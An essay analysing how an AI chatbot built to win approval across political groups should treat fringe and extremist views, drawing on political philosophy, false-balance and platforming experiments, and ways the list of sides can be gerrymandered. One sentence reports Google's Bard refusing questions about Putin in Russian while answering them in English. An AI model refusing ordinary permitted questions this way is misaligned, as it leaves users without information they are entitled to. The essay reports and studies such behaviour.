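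Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping similar answers, polling people about which are reasonable, and keeping those with a minimum level of support. In a polarised country, each camp might vote the other's answer out. After reading a balanced answer on school vouchers, one PARETO participant complained that "There are not two sides of this coin", though vouchers are an ordinary policy dispute and plenty of people support them.

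Alternatively, someone could write a list of unreasonable answers, and software could check whether a response implied any of them. Sorensen and colleagues admit that the window is hard to specify in practice, and they warn that a badly drawn one could create false balance. They suggest that a model state how much support or certainty each answer has. That would help with the claim that the earth is flat, since the reader would learn that the evidence is overwhelmingly against it. It would help less with a popular racist policy, because people object to the policy for reasons other than how much support it has.

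Existing models are a poor guide to where the window should be. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, measured which political positions 27 models would argue for. They told each model to play eight extreme political characters and write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online test with an economic and a social scale. Another model rated the essays. The positions each model would express covered from under 1% to about 67% of the test's political space. Most of the models would not, or could not, write convincingly for extreme authoritarian positions.

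The models are no longer new, and the method can't distinguish a refusal from a poor performance. Still, a developer who used one model's limits to set the limits of reasonable opinion would have set them very differently with another model. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi stress that their windows are "descriptive, not prescriptive".

Fisher and colleagues use something closer to a fixed list. They turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and decided that a model should answer them directly, without setting out several sides. In their tests, GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints in 68.8% of its responses. One advantage of using a human rights treaty or declaration is that the developer didn't write it. But the Universal Declaration includes a right to seek asylum, so a chatbot that treated every article as settled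 would take a position on part of the immigration debate.

### The case for letting extremists count

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for hearing unpopular views in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the popular opinion lacks. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for decades before accepting that continents move. Mill thought even a wholly false opinion should be heard, because people whose beliefs are never challenged will hold them as prejudices and forget the reasons for them. He thought people should hear such an opinion from those who really believe it, in its "most plausible and persuasive form".

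Mill's argument is a good reason to describe a fringe or extremist view well, but it doesn't show that the people who hold the view should help choose the answer. He wanted readers to understand opposing views so that they could judge them, and readers can do that whether or not the developer has measured anyone's approval.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe starts from conflict rather than the search for truth. In her theory of agonistic democracy, opponents will always have some incompatible values, and the aim is for them to treat each other as adversaries to defeat in a fair contest, not as enemies to destroy. Stray draws on her to argue that radical or repugnant factions reflect real tensions in society, and that excluding them risks a collapse into "brute power politics". Stray and colleagues similarly argue that an excluded faction is likely to attack democracy itself. How far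 exclusion has this effect is an empirical question.

Mouffe's view is narrower than this use of it suggests. She thinks adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what those values require, and she doesn't regard people who reject the basic institutions of democracy as legitimate adversaries. She would include many groups that a cautious developer might call extreme, such as anti-capitalists and hardline nationalists, but her theory doesn't require including a movement that wants to end elections.

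Stray's other model is the mediator who practises multi-partiality. In the words of a mediator he quotes, multi-partiality means "that I favor everyone equally", whereas an impartial mediator favours nobody. A multi-partial mediator takes each party's account seriously without deciding that the accounts are equally true or the parties equally good. In a civil war, mediators often have to talk to groups that have committed terrible crimes, because a peace agreement without those groups wouldn't stop the fighting.

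Mediators usually invite extremist groups because those groups could wreck an agreement. If a developer used the same criterion, an armed group would have a better claim to be a side than a peaceful one of the same size, which would reward violence. A small extremist group also has no comparable power over a chatbot, because everyone else can still rely on the chatbot if the group's members stop using it. The comparison with mediation is more convincing for a large movement, because a chatbot can't serve as a shared source if a quarter of the population rejects it.

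Stray's argument from equal dignity, that people "are not their ideas", does not depend on a group's size or power. According to Pennanen, Martha Nussbaum agrees that respect is for persons and not for their doctrines, but thinks doctrines are such a deep part of people's search for meaning that a government that denigrates a doctrine treats its followers as less worthy than other citizens.

Stray and colleagues make an exception for incitement to imminent violence, and Mill drew a similar line. He thought that people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. On this approach, whether an opinion is acceptable can depend on the setting, so incitement is no reason to exclude everyone who holds the opinion from the sides whose approval the AI seeks.

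### Is reasonableness a neutral test?

Critics say that appealing to what reasonable citizens could accept assumes the conclusion. James Bohman and Henry Richardson, whom Pennanen quotes, argue that Rawls's theory depends entirely on the idea of a reasonable citizen. If a reasonable person is by definition someone who accepts liberal values, saying that all reasonable people could accept a liberal rule adds little to saying that the rule is liberal.

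Billingham argues that Quong's rivals can use the same strategy. Liberal perfectionists, who think that the state should promote good ways of life, can define their own group of reasonable citizens and claim that their laws are justified to all of them. Non-liberals can do this too. A religious conservative could define reasonable people as those who accept the sanctity of life from conception and then claim that a ban on abortion is acceptable to every reasonable person.

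Quong would probably accept that his test isn't neutral. He tells Marshall that any justification has to start from some moral ideas, and that he doesn't expect to persuade people who reject minimal ideas of equality. A chatbot developer could be equally open and describe the chatbot's answers as balanced among people who accept one another as equals. That is a smaller claim than neutrality, but it would still cover most political disputes in a democracy.

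A more practical objection is that partisans can use the test against ordinary opponents. Opponents of abortion could say that supporters deny the equal standing of unborn children, and supporters could reply that a ban denies the equal standing of women. If both claims counted, the test would exclude both sides of the first issue in PARETO. Nussbaum also argues that Rawls's definition would exclude many major religions, because it requires theoretical coherence that their followers may lack even if they respect their fellow citizens.

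A narrower rule would apply only to positions that openly call for a group of adults to have fewer basic rights because of their race, religion or sex. It would cover neo-Nazism but neither side of the abortion debate. It would also miss extremists who avoid saying what they want. Missing them seems better than looking for hidden extremism, which a developer could find in almost any opponent.

Slavery provides the best case for screening out some positions. Stephen Douglas, who debated Abraham Lincoln in 1858, wanted national politics to avoid the moral question and let settlers in each territory decide whether to allow slavery. In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel asks how Rawls can avoid Douglas's position and oppose slavery without presupposing a moral view. A chatbot that sought equal approval among American voters in 1858 would have had the same problem. Defenders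 of slavery would easily have passed any inclusion threshold, while the survey would have left out the people they enslaved.

Rawls's test would exclude defenders of slavery only if it covered everyone in the country. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1857 that black Americans could not be citizens, so a slaveholder could have claimed to accept the equality of all citizens. An Overton window based on public opinion would have worked even worse. It would have included slavery, and it might have excluded full racial equality, which most white Americans, including many who opposed slavery, rejected at the time.

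Fisher and colleagues use "Should we have slavery?" as an example of a question with little or no debate. That is true now, but in 1858, when the question mattered far more, their criterion would have classed it as debated. A moral test could have given the right answer then, but only if the people applying it had been less prejudiced than most of their contemporaries. Today's developers may not meet that condition either, which is a reason to keep the list of excluded positions short.

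*Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* points out that Rawls sometimes asked for agreement only among the reasonable doctrines that were likely to last and gain "a sizable body of adherents". A developer could similarly use both a headcount to leave out tiny groups and a moral test to leave out large groups that openly reject equality.

Some objections to Rawls matter less for a chatbot than for a state. *Justification, coercion, and the place of public reason* (Van Schoelandt, 2014) discusses the worry that a state which must justify coercion to every citizen could not justify protecting basic rights against deeply illiberal people. Excluding those people from the group owed a justification avoids this problem, but Sleat objects that the state would still be forcing them to live by principles they don't accept. A chatbot that ignores a neo-Nazi's rating doesn't force him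 to do anything, since he can reject its answer and look elsewhere.

### Describing a view without seeking its holders' approval

Both camps can agree that a chatbot should describe extremist views accurately when they are relevant. They disagree about whether to score the chatbot on approval from people who hold those views, and the answer depends partly on the survey questions.

In Stray's original proposal, people would say whether an answer fairly includes their perspective alongside others. A white nationalist could say yes to an answer that stated his aims correctly and then explained why most people find them abhorrent. PARETO's main results are instead based on whether people agree with the statement "I approve of this AI response". The same man might well disagree with that statement because the answer criticizes his views.

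For ordinary partisans, the wording of the question made some difference. Balance lowered approval by up to 0.10 on average, but lowered fairness ratings by no more than 0.02. On abortion, approval from the more conservative side fell by 0.26. People can apparently accept that an answer is fair while liking it less. But approval and fairness ratings still correlated strongly, so asking about fairness won't remove all the influence of dislike.

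Seeking approval from opposing groups might work less well with extremists. A movement that publicly calls for "remigration" may want to expel citizens by force, and its supporters might rate a plain statement of that aim as unfair because the movement prefers the euphemism. They would approve more if the chatbot used the euphemism, but other users would then know less about what the movement wanted. So the developer needs to check accuracy in a way that doesn't reward concealment, such as comparing the chatbot's description with the movement's own speeches and documents.

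Describing a view fairly therefore doesn't commit a developer to seeking its holders' approval. Stray's argument from respect supports describing people's views accurately and without insults. It gives weaker support for letting those people influence what others read, especially when they aim to deny others the respect the argument depends on. Rawls's veil of ignorance seems to support the same conclusion. Someone who didn't know which group they belonged to would have to consider that the movement might target them. An answer that played down a plan to expel them would probably harm them more than losing an approval score would harm the movement's supporters.

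### Between full membership and exclusion

A developer could describe an extremist position without counting its holders' approval. This follows Quong's distinction between having rights and being someone to whom the rules must be justified. To check the description, the developer could use an ideological Turing test, which Stray mentions as a modern standard of fair debate. In this test, judges try to tell whether a statement of a view comes from a believer or an outsider. If people who hold the view can't tell an AI's summary from one by a fellow believer, the summary is probably faithful. They could expose a caricature of their view, but the rest of the answer wouldn't need their approval.

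This seems the best default for positions that openly reject equality, and for fringe factual beliefs that are relevant to a question. Its weakness is that supporters of a large movement would eventually learn that their ratings didn't count, and they might stop trusting the chatbot even if it described them accurately.

Alternatively, the developer could count extremists' approval but cap its weight. Maximin has no weights to reduce, so the developer would have to limit their influence another way. It could first find the best answer for the other sides, then let the extremist side choose among answers that are nearly as good for those sides. The scores below are invented.

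| Response | Side 1 | Side 2 | Extremist side | Lowest of sides 1 and 2 | Lowest of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| K | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| L | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

If the extremist side is not scored, maximin selects J. If it counts as a full side, maximin selects L, which lowers the other two sides' scores by more than 0.20 each. Under a cap of 0.05, the developer considers only responses whose lowest score with sides 1 and 2 is within 0.05 of the best such score. Only J and K qualify, and the developer selects K because the extremist side prefers it. Compared with J, K triples the extremist side's approval and lowers that of the other two sides by 0.02 each.

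K might be better than J because it drops an unnecessary insult, or it might just be better liked because it leaves out an embarrassing fact. The scores alone wouldn't show which, so someone would have to read both answers. The size of the cap is also arbitrary, and neither Rawls nor Stray offers a principle for giving a group a little influence but not an equal share. A cap makes most sense when the developer is unsure whether a large group is extremist, because it limits the damage from a mistake in either direction.

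A third possibility is to define a side by its grievance rather than by the programme it supports. Suppose 15% of voters in a country support a party that wants to strip an ethnic minority of citizenship, and many of them say they turned to it because of high rents and factory closures. The developer could treat everyone who is angry about rents and jobs as one side, including those who reject the party's solution. The AI would take these complaints seriously and report the party's plan as one response to them, but the developer would not measure approval among the plan's supporters as a separate group.

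Some philosophers Pennanen discusses make similar distinctions. Bohman thinks toleration in the strong sense applies to the perspectives behind people's reasons, not directly to the reasons themselves. Quong contrasts a neo-Nazi march with parents who send their children to an illiberal religious school. He says the marchers' main aim is unreasonable, but the parents also have some reasonable interests, which the state has to weigh before it interferes.

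Forming a side around supporters' grievance about rent, rather than their plan to expel an ethnic group, gives them a reason to keep using the chatbot without asking the group to accept the plan as an equal side. It can also be patronising. Some supporters would say they care about ethnicity, not rent, and a chatbot that insisted otherwise would misrepresent them, which cross-group approval is meant to prevent. Sometimes the grievance is itself prejudiced, as when people complain that a minority holds too many good jobs. A developer would have to ask supporters what they want, report their answer accurately, and form a side around the grievance only if a substantial number of them would recognise it as their own.

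## What happens when a fringe position is shown or left out

A chatbot can describe a fringe or extremist position without counting its holders' approval, but the description might do harm. Many people predict that repeating a bad idea will spread it. Stray and colleagues take this criticism seriously, but reply that an idea with enough believers to cause a recognisable controversy is no longer just a fringe position. They worry more about a backlash from people who are shut out. Experiments give fairly good evidence on whether showing a view spreads it. It is much harder to test whether leaving the view out radicalises the people who hold it, and most of the evidence on that comes from elections.

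### Fringe claims beside an expert consensus

False balance means giving two views equal standing when nearly all the evidence supports one of them. Dixon and Clarke studied it in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), using the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. They randomly assigned 327 people to read claims for and against the link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or an unrelated article. People who read both sets of claims were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism, and more likely to believe that experts were divided.

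Those readers had no other information. If an article quotes one doctor on each side, it is reasonable to guess that doctors disagree. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, dealt with this problem by telling all participants how many experts held each view.

In one of his experiments, 393 Americans each saw a statement about economics and what percentage of a panel of leading economists agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists were nearly unanimous on some statements, such as that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars (93% agreed and 2% disagreed). They were split on others, such as whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs (38% to 36%). Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each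 side.

The comments made little difference when the economists were split. When the economists were nearly unanimous, people who read the comments thought there was much less agreement, even though the correct percentages were on the same screen. These readers were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The effect was modest, accounting for about 3% of the variation in perceived agreement.

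Koehler found much the same with films. Participants estimated the overall scores of ten unnamed films after seeing how many good, mixed and bad reviews each had received. Reading an excerpt from the best review and one from the worst made them less able to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones. Across three versions of the experiment, the effect was 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. It was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which forced them to read it.

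Results vary across studies. Koehler reports that Corbett and Durfee (2004) found no reliable effect from adding a dissenting expert to a newspaper article. Jensen and Hurley (2012) found that conflicting articles made readers less certain about one scientific issue and more certain about another.

Koehler offers several possible explanations for his results. People may give too much weight to a dissenter even when they know that someone picked the comment because it dissents. The conflict might simply make them unsure. Or they may take two opposing comments as a sign of two similar-sized camps and move their guesses towards the middle. The last explanation would be the most worrying in a chatbot's answers, because PARETO's balanced format gives each side an equally long paragraph. Koehler suggests testing this explanation by showing comments in proportion to the number of experts who agree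 with them, which resembles Wikipedia's due-weight rule.

The problem can also arise on questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon. An answer with one paragraph for the tax and one against it could still lead readers to underestimate how much economists agree about its cost.

### Stating the weight of the evidence

In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that reading a contrarian view reduced how much expert agreement people perceived, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. An obvious remedy is to include both views and add that most experts accept one of them. Northwestern University (2022) reports that emphasising the broader consensus reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers.

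This is compatible with Koehler's results. Everyone in his experiments saw the expert count, so he could show that the count did not fully cancel the effect of the comments, but not how large that effect would have been without it. He cites earlier studies in which such statements reduced the effect of false balance. In one of them, Dixon, McKeever and colleagues found that the numbers offset more of its effect on people's beliefs about vaccines when shown with a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

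Stating a consensus can also help when no dissenter appears. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, 163 people read about the medical consensus on vaccine safety and 43 did not. Those who read about it estimated scientific agreement at 90% on average, compared with 84% for those who did not. They also believed less strongly in a link between vaccines and autism, at 2.15 against 3.07 on the study's scale. The control group was small, but the differences are in the same direction as the other results.

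A chatbot should probably state the consensus first, then describe a fringe factual belief more briefly as a minority view. Giving each view a paragraph of equal length and adding the percentage of experts who agree would help a little, but some readers would still think the experts were divided.

### Interviews with extremists

Expert consensus can't settle whether a country should stop admitting people of a certain religion. But readers can be wrong about how many of their fellow citizens support such a ban, and reading a description of it might change both that estimate and their own opinion.

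Bolet and Foos (2025), in *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views*, tested both effects with real Sky News interviews. They played 5,062 Australians either a weather report or an interview with Blair Cottrell, who wanted to keep out immigrants he considered culturally too different. In Britain, 5,482 people heard either a weather report or one of two versions of an interview with Tommy Robinson, who wanted a temporary halt to the building of mosques. One version left out the journalist's objections, and the other included them, including his request for the source of a false claim about immigrants and rape.

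The unchallenged interviews raised agreement with the activists' statements by three to five percentage points, or 0.16 standard deviations in Australia and 0.18 in Britain. People who heard the journalist challenge Robinson agreed with him about as much as people who heard the weather, so the challenge prevented persuasion but didn't turn listeners against his views. Even the challenged interview raised listeners' estimates of how much of the public shared those views, though by less than the unchallenged one did.

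Bolet and Foos also told some listeners that the recording came from a YouTube channel and others that it came from Sky News. This made almost no difference, which suggests the broadcaster's prestige wasn't the cause. A chatbot that repeated an activist's arguments might therefore have a similar effect even if nobody thought it gave him any status.

The experiment used a weather report as its comparison, so it does not show what a short, neutral summary of the same views would do. A higher estimate of public support can also be more accurate. About a third of Australians agreed with Cottrell's statements after hearing only the weather, so anyone who had guessed 10% would have been closer with a higher guess. A chatbot could reduce much of the guesswork by giving the polling figure, although Koehler's results suggest that some readers would not fully take it into account.

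### Experiments with chatbots

No published experiment appears to have varied whether a chatbot's answer includes a fringe view and then measured what readers believe. The closest studies each cover part of the question.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons (2026)* found that language models did not drift towards false balance when a user doubted established science. The main tests were about climate change, with further tests on vaccines and evolution. This is reassuring about what models write under pressure from sceptical users, but training a model to win equal approval would apply a different kind of pressure. The study also did not measure how the answers affected readers.

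People may respond differently to an argument from a chatbot than to the same argument on television. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface (2026)* describes research in which people saw chatbots as less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them than human sources, and so resisted opposing views less. There is preliminary evidence that this can reduce hostility towards the other group, which would be welcome when a chatbot explains one mainstream camp's views to another. But if readers are less resistant, a paragraph supporting a vaccine myth without a rebuttal could do more damage in a chatbot's answer than in a newspaper.

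*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities (2026)* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a policy question. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. It persuaded people across topics and party groups, but less so when they perceived it as politically biased. So a chatbot that treats a group unfairly may be less able to correct that group's false beliefs. This is a good practical reason to describe people's views accurately, though it doesn't show that a fringe view needs equal space.

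### Shutting out radical parties

Examples of chatbots leaving things out are easy to find. Urman and Makhortykh found that Google's Bard declined questions about Vladimir Putin when they were asked in Russian but answered them in English. Evidence of how such refusals affect users is harder to find, and the best available substitute is research on how established political parties treat radical ones.

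Established parties can refuse to cooperate with a radical party, a policy known as a cordon sanitaire. They can also accommodate it by adopting some of its positions. In 2007, Joost van Spanje and Wouter van der Brug argued that anti-immigration parties in Western Europe tended to stay extreme when other parties shut them out, and to moderate otherwise. This supports the idea that exclusion can do harm. But established parties are more likely to shun the parties that are least willing to moderate, so the exclusion may be partly a result of the extremism. The finding is also about party programmes, and voters may behave differently.

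Bonnie Meguid argued that accommodation takes votes from radical parties because voters no longer need them, but Jean-Marie Le Pen, who led France's Front National for decades, said that voters "prefer the original to the copy". In *Does accommodation work?*, Krause, Cohen and Abou-Chadi (2022) compared the two predictions using 108 West European elections between 1976 and 2017. They measured how far each mainstream party's manifesto had moved against immigration since the previous election, and how the radical right's vote had changed.

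A one-unit move on their scale was associated with a change of 0.04 percentage points in the radical right's vote share, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.37, so they found no sign that accommodation weakened the radical right. They also used surveys of 144,545 people in 70 elections to see who had switched parties. After a mainstream party moved one unit, the radical right gained an extra 0.08 percentage points of voters from it and lost an extra 0.04 to it. The gain was statistically significant, but the net effect was not.

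Van Spanje reported in 2018 that accommodation works when established parties combine it with isolation. Krause and colleagues found the opposite, with larger losses to the radical right where a cordon sanitaire was in place. They warn that their study can't establish causes, since mainstream parties may move to the right because the radical right is already growing. Cohen, quoted by the University of Mannheim, says radical right parties have so far been "relatively immune" to what established parties do.

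These studies don't clearly support the prediction that exclusion radicalises people. They don't refute it either, since none of them followed individual supporters to see whether exclusion made them more hostile to democracy.

### From parties to chatbots

A mainstream party that copies a radical party's immigration policy promises to carry it out, but a chatbot that explains the policy does not. Krause and colleagues' results are therefore not evidence against describing radical views. They are more relevant to a chatbot that softens its answers to please a radical party's supporters. Maximin could require such concessions if those supporters counted as a side, and the results give some reason to doubt that the concessions would win them over. The comparison is loose, though, because people vote partly to get a policy and usually ask a chatbot for information.

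In a cordon sanitaire, other parties openly keep a party out of government, but it still appears on the ballot and in the news. A chatbot does something closer to this when it describes extremists' position without counting their approval. Leaving the view out of an answer altogether is a poor match, because most users won't notice the omission, though those who hold the view probably will.

Removing activists from social media is a closer comparison. Bolet and Foos cite studies showing that such removals, including those after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, reduced exposure to extreme-right activists. This is evidence that exclusion can limit the spread of a view, but it doesn't show what happened to the activists' most committed followers.

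Those followers have an option that voters lack, because someone can build them their own chatbot. Stray and colleagues mainly fear that hostile groups will end up with separate sources, and election results can't measure that. There is some evidence that people are drawn to sources that treat their views well. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots (2026)*, participants rated their trust in a chatbot at an average of 4.56 when it opposed their views, 5.17 when it reinforced them and 5.49 when it was balanced. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a larger study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, in which more than 10,000 Americans rated models' answers to 30 political questions. They were more likely to trust answers from models instructed to be neutral.

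Neither result shows how someone reacts when a chatbot leaves out their view. Hall also warns that people may perceive bias when a chatbot simply states the facts, and he and his colleagues plan to test questions with clear factual answers. An accurate answer might damage the trust of someone who believes vaccines cause autism, whether or not it mentions that belief.

### The cost to other users

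Adding a view to an answer can also annoy people who reject it. In PARETO, replacing a one-sided answer with a balanced one lowered approval only slightly on average, but it fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services.

Stray and colleagues do not specify whether these losses are points on the approval scale or percentages of the original score. If an answer for one side scored 0.80, a fall of 26 points would leave 0.54, while a fall of 26 per cent would leave 0.59. Points seem more likely because the charts draw each loss as a distance on the scale from 0 to 1, but the loss on abortion is large either way.

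The researchers' explanation is that some participants disapproved of seeing the other side at all. This fits the hostile media effect, the well-established tendency of people with strong opinions to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. But answers were limited to about 150 words, so adding the opposing case also shortened the reader's own, and some readers may have disliked the closing line about trade-offs. And of the people who disliked a balanced answer, 20% complained that it was unclear or incoherent, compared with 6% of those who disliked a one-sided answer.

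Few participants objected to balance itself. Only 4% of ratings of balanced answers were very low (an average of 0.25 or less), and about a tenth of the comments with those ratings complained of false balance, or roughly four ratings in a thousand. The participant who insisted that school vouchers have only one side was also unusual, since both sides rated the best answers on vouchers at about 0.70.

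However, these figures come from disputes between large camps. Readers might object far more to a paragraph arguing that vaccines cause autism, or that a minority should lose its citizenship. A developer can't assume the average loss would stay small for views like these.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could give several thousand people the same assistant for six months and randomly vary how it handles a few fringe and extremist positions. One version would leave them out. Another would describe each in a sentence and state how many experts or members of the public accept it. A third would give each position a full paragraph, and a fourth would add a rebuttal to that paragraph. The mainstream views would get the same space in every version, so a shorter account of the reader's own side couldn't cause a fall in approval.

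The researchers would measure ordinary users' trust, their agreement with the position, and their estimates of how many people hold it. They would compare the estimates with the real figures, because users aren't harmed by learning that a view is more common than they thought. A change of opinion isn't necessarily harmful either. Stray and colleagues point out that an AI that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them.

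The researchers would also have to recruit people who already held the positions, then record whether they kept using the assistant, what they used instead if they stopped, and whether they became more willing to excuse violence or ignore election results. Each version would need roughly 540 such people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, about the size Bolet and Foos found. If 2% of the public held the position, the researchers would have to screen nearly 110,000 people to find enough for four versions, which would be expensive.

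Ethics would be another obstacle. Bolet and Foos corrected the activists' claims as soon as their survey ended, which protected participants but meant the study could not measure lasting effects. A six-month trial would leave some people with uncorrected claims for much longer, so the version with a full paragraph and no rebuttal might have to end sooner or exclude dangerous medical myths.

Assigning versions to individuals would also miss any anger that spreads through a movement once its leaders can tell supporters that a popular chatbot is censoring them. To measure that anger, a developer would have to use different versions in different regions and tell people about it. If believers in the regions where their view was omitted were no quicker to leave the chatbot and grew no more hostile than believers elsewhere, there would be little reason to fear leaving fringe views out. If many of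 them switched to a chatbot run by their own movement, and the one-sentence description kept believers elsewhere from leaving without misleading anyone else, developers should include it.

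## How the set of sides can be gerrymandered

As an earlier example showed, removing a side from the list can change which answer counts as balanced. Merging a group with another, or dividing it between two others, can do the same. Whoever draws up the list therefore has some of the power that politicians have when they draw electoral districts.

### Packing and cracking

Gerrymandering means drawing district boundaries to favour a party. Mapmakers mainly use two techniques, cracking and packing. Cracking spreads the opposing party's voters over many districts so that they fall short of a majority in each. Packing crowds them into a few districts, which they win by far more votes than they need.

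Suppose 25 voters live in five districts of five people, and 10 vote Red and 15 vote Blue. If a map spreads the Reds evenly, with two in each district, Blue wins all five seats. If it instead packs nine Blues and one Red into two districts, the other three each have three Reds and two Blues, so Red wins three of the five seats with 40% of the vote. Mori (2026) notes in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* that gerrymandering can nearly double a party's representation in a two-party system with one winner per district.

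### Four lists of sides for the same people

Suppose that 100 people belong to three blocs with different positions on an issue. A and B have 40 members each, and C has 20. A chatbot could give one of two answers, R1 or R2. R1 scores 0.8 with A, 0.7 with B and 0.2 with C, while R2 scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. The designer uses maximin, which picks the answer whose lowest score is higher.

| Sides on the list | Lowest score for R1 | Lowest score for R2 | Winner |
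|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.20 | 0.50 | R2 |
| A, and B merged with C | 0.53 | 0.50 | R1 |
| A with half of C, and B with half of C | 0.60 | 0.52 | R1 |
| A and B only | 0.70 | 0.50 | R1 |

The designer can redraw the sides in three ways without anyone changing their opinion of either answer. If C merges with B, the new side has 60 members and its average for R1 is (40 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.2)/60 = 0.53. Splitting C evenly between A and B is a form of cracking. Each half of C joins a bloc four times its size, so its low opinion of R1 only lowers the averages to 0.68 and 0.60. The designer can also leave C out, perhaps by calling its position too marginal.

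A different imbalance function wouldn't prevent this. Under each of the three lists where R1 wins, R1 scores at least as high as R2 with both sides and higher with at least one. R2 is therefore off the Pareto frontier, and R1 also wins if the designer minimises the absolute difference or the log ratio.

Packing a party's voters into a few districts wastes votes in an election, but putting all of a group's members in their own side increases the group's influence under maximin, because one side's low score can decide the result. A designer who wanted to weaken a group would split it among several sides or merge it with a larger group.

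It isn't obvious which of the four lists is rigged. R1 averages 0.64 across all 100 people and R2 averages 0.52, and 80 people belong to blocs that prefer R1. R1's supporters could say that someone invented side C so that a fifth of the population could overrule the rest. Members of C could reply that cross-group approval exists to prevent answers like R1, which a fifth of the population strongly dislikes. To settle this, the designer needs a reason for counting or excluding C that doesn't depend on which answer wins.

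### How five people can block an answer

Suppose a fourth bloc, D, has five members, who rate R1 at 0 and R2 at 0.05. The chatbot could also give a bland answer, R3, which says little more than that the issue is controversial. All four blocs rate R3 at 0.3. If D counts as a side, the lowest scores are 0 for R1, 0.05 for R2 and 0.3 for R3, so R3 wins. Counting D as a side therefore lets five people out of 105 replace an answer that everyone else rated at 0.5 or 0.6 with one that everyone rates at 0.3.

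D's members may be sincere. Under maximin, a side that disliked every answer equally would have little influence, but D dislikes the empty answer slightly less than the others, which is enough to give it influence. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) raised a similar worry in *Bridging Systems*, that social media feeds that promote whatever opposing groups both like might end up promoting mostly harmless, widely acceptable material such as cat videos.

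The score of a tiny side is also unstable. On PARETO's five-point scale, an average of 0.05 from five people means that four chose "strongly disagree" and one chose "disagree". If two of the four had chosen "agree" instead, D's score for R2 would be 0.35 and R2 would win, so two people would have changed the answer that everyone sees.

The cap suggested earlier for extremist sides would stop D from blocking R2. With a cap of 0.05, D could choose only among answers whose lowest score with A, B and C was at least 0.45, and R3's lowest score is well below that. But D would then have almost no protection, even if it were a persecuted minority with good reasons to dislike R2.

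Large sides can also block answers by exaggerating their dislike of them. When A, B and C are the sides, A prefers R1 but R2 wins. If A's members rated R2 at 0.1 instead of 0.5, R2's lowest score would fall below R1's and R1 would win. C could retaliate by rating R1 at 0, and R2 would win again, but the scores would be a poor measure of what either side thought. PARETO's participants had no reason to exaggerate because their ratings didn't change any chatbot, but they would have one if a developer used the ratings to choose answers.

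### The survey question

PARETO sorted people by their answer to one survey question per issue, so the wording determined who was on which side. For gun control, Stray and colleagues found three common questions: whether it is more important to protect gun rights or control gun violence, whether people favour stricter gun laws, and whether it is more important to protect the right to own guns or to control gun ownership. They based their own question on the last, which pollsters had used in 39 surveys since 1993.

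That choice is sensible, but a gun owner who wants background checks might choose stricter laws in one survey and gun rights in another. Suppose 30 people want strict gun control, 30 oppose any new law, and 40 want gun rights with background checks. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Strict gun control (30) | Gun rights with checks (40) | No new laws (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards gun control | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
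| Even-handed | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

If the question puts the 40 moderates with the supporters of strict control, the leaning answer's lowest score is 0.30 and the even-handed answer wins with 0.45. If it puts them with the opponents of new laws, that side's average for the leaning answer rises to 0.47, and the leaning answer wins. So a designer who wants to favour one camp can fill the other camp with moderates, who raise its average score for the answer the designer prefers.

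Small details of wording can matter too. PARETO's question on student debt was about cancelling $10,000 per borrower, but the positions it offered participants mentioned no amount. Someone who would cancel $10,000 but not $100,000 could reasonably have chosen either side.

### The threshold and the sample

With D included, A and B each make up 38% of the 105 people, C makes up 19% and D just under 5%. An inclusion threshold of 4% admits all four blocs, and R3 wins. A threshold of 10% leaves out D, and R2 wins. A threshold of 20% also leaves out C, and R1 wins. All three thresholds sound reasonable, so a designer who had seen the ratings could choose the winner by choosing the threshold, or k in a proportional method.

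Recruitment can change a side's score without changing the list of sides. C's average of 0.2 for R1 could come from 15 people who rate it at 0 and five who rate it at 0.8. A recruiter who reached only those five would record a score of 0.8 for C. R1 would then win, and the recruiter could truthfully report that all three sides took part.

In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) showed that an organiser can tilt the results without changing who takes part. When people have time to judge only some of the items, the organiser can use their past judgements to predict who will rate which items highly, and assign the items accordingly. Everyone answers honestly, and the number of ratings per person and per item stays the same.

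In the smallest case of one proven theorem, 27 people have preferences among three options. For each pair of options, 15 people prefer one and 12 prefer the other. If each person judges only one pair, an organiser who knows their views can assign nine people to each pair so that six of them hold the minority view on it. The minority view then wins all three comparisons.

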